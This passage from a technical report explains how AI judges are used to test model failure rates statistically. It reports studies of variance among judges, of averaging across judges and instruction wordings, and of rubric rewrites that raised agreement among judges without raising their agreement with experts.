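The model passes if the judge flags fewer than this by at least 1.645 standard errors, which keeps the risk of passing a model at the limit to 5%. The standard error includes the uncertainty in *t* and *f*.

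This uncertainty can make it impossible for a model to pass. For example, the judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of safe responses would flag 7.6% of responses from a model at a 3% failure limit. With 10,000 judge scores and a human sample of 97 safe and three unsafe responses, the standard error is about 2.2 points, almost all of it from estimating *f*, so a model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 3.9% of its responses. But the judge would flag about 5% of responses even from a model that never fails. Human raters could certify that model without the judge by finding no failures in 100 responses.

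Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test has more power than the human ratings alone. The same judge easily meets this condition when the model fails 20% of the time and the limit is 25%. With a 2% failure rate and a 3% limit, the judge would have to flag no more than about 1% of safe responses to meet it.

Feng and colleagues simulated a failure-rate limit of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge scores, then tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses. The risk of wrongly passing a model stayed near 5%, but the method beat human ratings alone only when the judge was good. PPI usually had more power than their method. Neither matched a test that used the judge's exact error rates, so a larger human sample would still have helped. They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, which are often the ones that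 matter most in safety.

### Agreement among AI judges

Using several AI judges reduces the dependence on any one of them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three AI judges classified 141 items from a safety benchmark. The study varied the judges' instructions (five wordings) and their temperature (three settings), and repeated each combination eight times, for 50,760 judgments in all. In the latest version of the paper, the main sources of variance are:

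| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | Under 0.5% |

The choice of judge therefore mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. A D-study projected that using three judges with three wordings each would give a standard error 49% lower than using one judge with one wording, at nine times the cost. The estimate of the variance due to judges is uncertain because it is based on only three judges. An April 2026 version of the paper attributed 43.9% of the variance to the item × judge interaction instead.

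The difference between the two versions matters for an absolute safety score, because adding items reduces only the item × judge variance. In a before-and-after comparison, a judge's harshness mostly cancels out, as a human rater's does. A judge that favours either the before or the after condition is a greater danger there, and the study's method does not separate out this condition × judge variance.

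Averaging can also make the judges agree slightly more often with people. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena votes, a single judge's scores gave the same winner as the human vote 67.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the average over three judges and five wordings. When the judges compared the two responses directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

But AI judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges apply rubrics from three benchmarks. They found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and asked one of the judges to rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with experts, measured by a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations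 from HealthBench and on a set of everyday dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria that Han and Kim had set in advance.

Clarifying the same number of other clauses barely changed agreement among the judges on the news summaries, so targeting the disputed clauses worked as intended. The new wording probably gave the judges a shared interpretation that was no closer to the experts' than their earlier ones were. Han and Kim deliberately used no human ratings to edit the rubrics. A developer who does use them to improve a rubric needs a separate random sample for the correction. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the responses used to tune it than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.
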